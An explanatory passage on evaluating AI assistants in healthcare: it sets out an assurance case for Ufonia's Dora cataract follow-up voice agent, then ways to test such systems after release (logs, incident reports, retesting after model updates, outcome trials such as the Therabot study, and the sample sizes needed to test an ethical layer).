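### The assurance case for Dora

A hospital needs more than good test results to decide whether to use an assistant. Engineers often bring different kinds of evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument in which a main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) presents one for Dora, a voice agent from Ufonia. Dora telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and identifies who needs to speak to a clinician. At the time, 12 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the UK had commissioned it.

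The main claim is that using Dora for this purpose is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object. It depends on a claim about justice, that the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are distributed fairly among patients, clinicians, hospitals and the developer. The justice claim depends in turn on claims that Dora brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and does not unduly restrict people's autonomy. A further claim, about transparency, is that the evidence is visible and good enough to support the others.

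| Claim | Evidence | How well it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dora identifies patients who need a clinician | Compared with an ophthalmologist who did not know its decisions, it caught 94% of them and correctly cleared 86% of the others | Well for cataract follow-up, though the true catch rate could be as low as 85% |
| Patients accept it | 170 patients, with an average age of 76, gave a median score of 9 out of 10 for recommending it | Fairly well |
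| It saves appointments | Of 742 patients who completed a call, 445 no longer needed one | Well, but Dora had made 1,015 calls, so the share of all calls was 44% |
| Clinicians benefit | Arguments that it frees them from routine work | Poorly, because it may also leave them with only the difficult cases |
| It respects autonomy | Patients can hang up, but individual clinicians rarely have a say in its use | Unsettled |
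| Benefits and burdens fall fairly | Discussion in workshops | Unsettled, especially for clinicians and for patients who do not speak English |

Kaas and colleagues were most concerned about clinicians, who could become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for a system they barely control. Dora can call 80 patients at once, so no clinician could listen to every call and step in. The team suggested making clear who is responsible for what, and giving patients a choice of a human caller or a number to ring with concerns.

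The process was useful because it showed that the team had considered the risks to patients in much more depth than those to clinicians. But these were interim findings from four workshops that the team held among themselves, and three of its six members worked for Ufonia. Showing that nobody could reasonably object is hard without asking the people affected. Kaas and colleagues planned to bring in patients, frontline clinicians and regulators next.

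An operator could use the same structure for an ethical layer. To support the claim that the layer hands suicidal users over to a person in time, for example, the operator would need a consistent rule, an accurate extractor, and records of how quickly someone reached those users.

### Testing after release

**Logs** are the most widely available evidence, and the review of Dora's 1,015 consecutive calls shows how a hospital can use them. Finding a layer's misses is harder. In the illustrative example, one message in 10,000 is a missed crisis, so a random sample of 1,000 messages would probably contain none. Reviewers should also look at conversations that are more likely to contain a miss, such as those that ended in a complaint or that a second detector flagged. VERA-MH's judging step can run on real conversations as well as simulated ones, but an operator would have to protect users' privacy.

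**Incident reports** exist mainly for medical devices, whose makers must tell regulators about serious incidents. This requirement covers Dora, a registered device in the UK, but generally not a chatbot that disclaims any medical purpose. The public has learned about harm from such chatbots mostly through users, journalists and lawsuits, as with Tessa. These sources can show that a chatbot failed, but not how often.

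Retesting after a model update is now fairly cheap. Belli and colleagues estimate a full run of VERA-MH costs about $220. They also warn that companies can change a model without notice, and that the software around it may change even if the version number stays fixed. An operator that rents its model should therefore run a small fixed set of tests every day, and the full set whenever the results shift or the supplier announces an update. In TechTarget's *New framework aims to drive ethical AI use in mental health*, a Spring Health executive says the FDA's advisers clearly emphasised continuous monitoring in a discussion. Their view was only advice, and an operator outside the device rules can usually decide for itself whether to retest.

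**Trials that measure outcomes** exist for some assistants. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a four-week randomised trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among users, significantly more than in a waiting-list group. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial did not show how safe the bot would be without supervision. The Oxford study measured what members of the public decided to do, but only in hypothetical cases.

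No published trial seems to have randomly assigned users to the same assistant with and without an ethical layer. One reason may be that such a trial would need many people. Suppose that 10% of users in crisis contact a human service when the assistant has no layer, and 15% do when it has one. A trial would need about 680 people in crisis per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At one crisis per 1,000 messages, that is about 680,000 messages per group. A hospital might need years to collect them, but the largest chatbot companies could do so in a day. These companies could also release a finished layer to randomly chosen users first and compare them with those still waiting, so that nobody goes without it for long.
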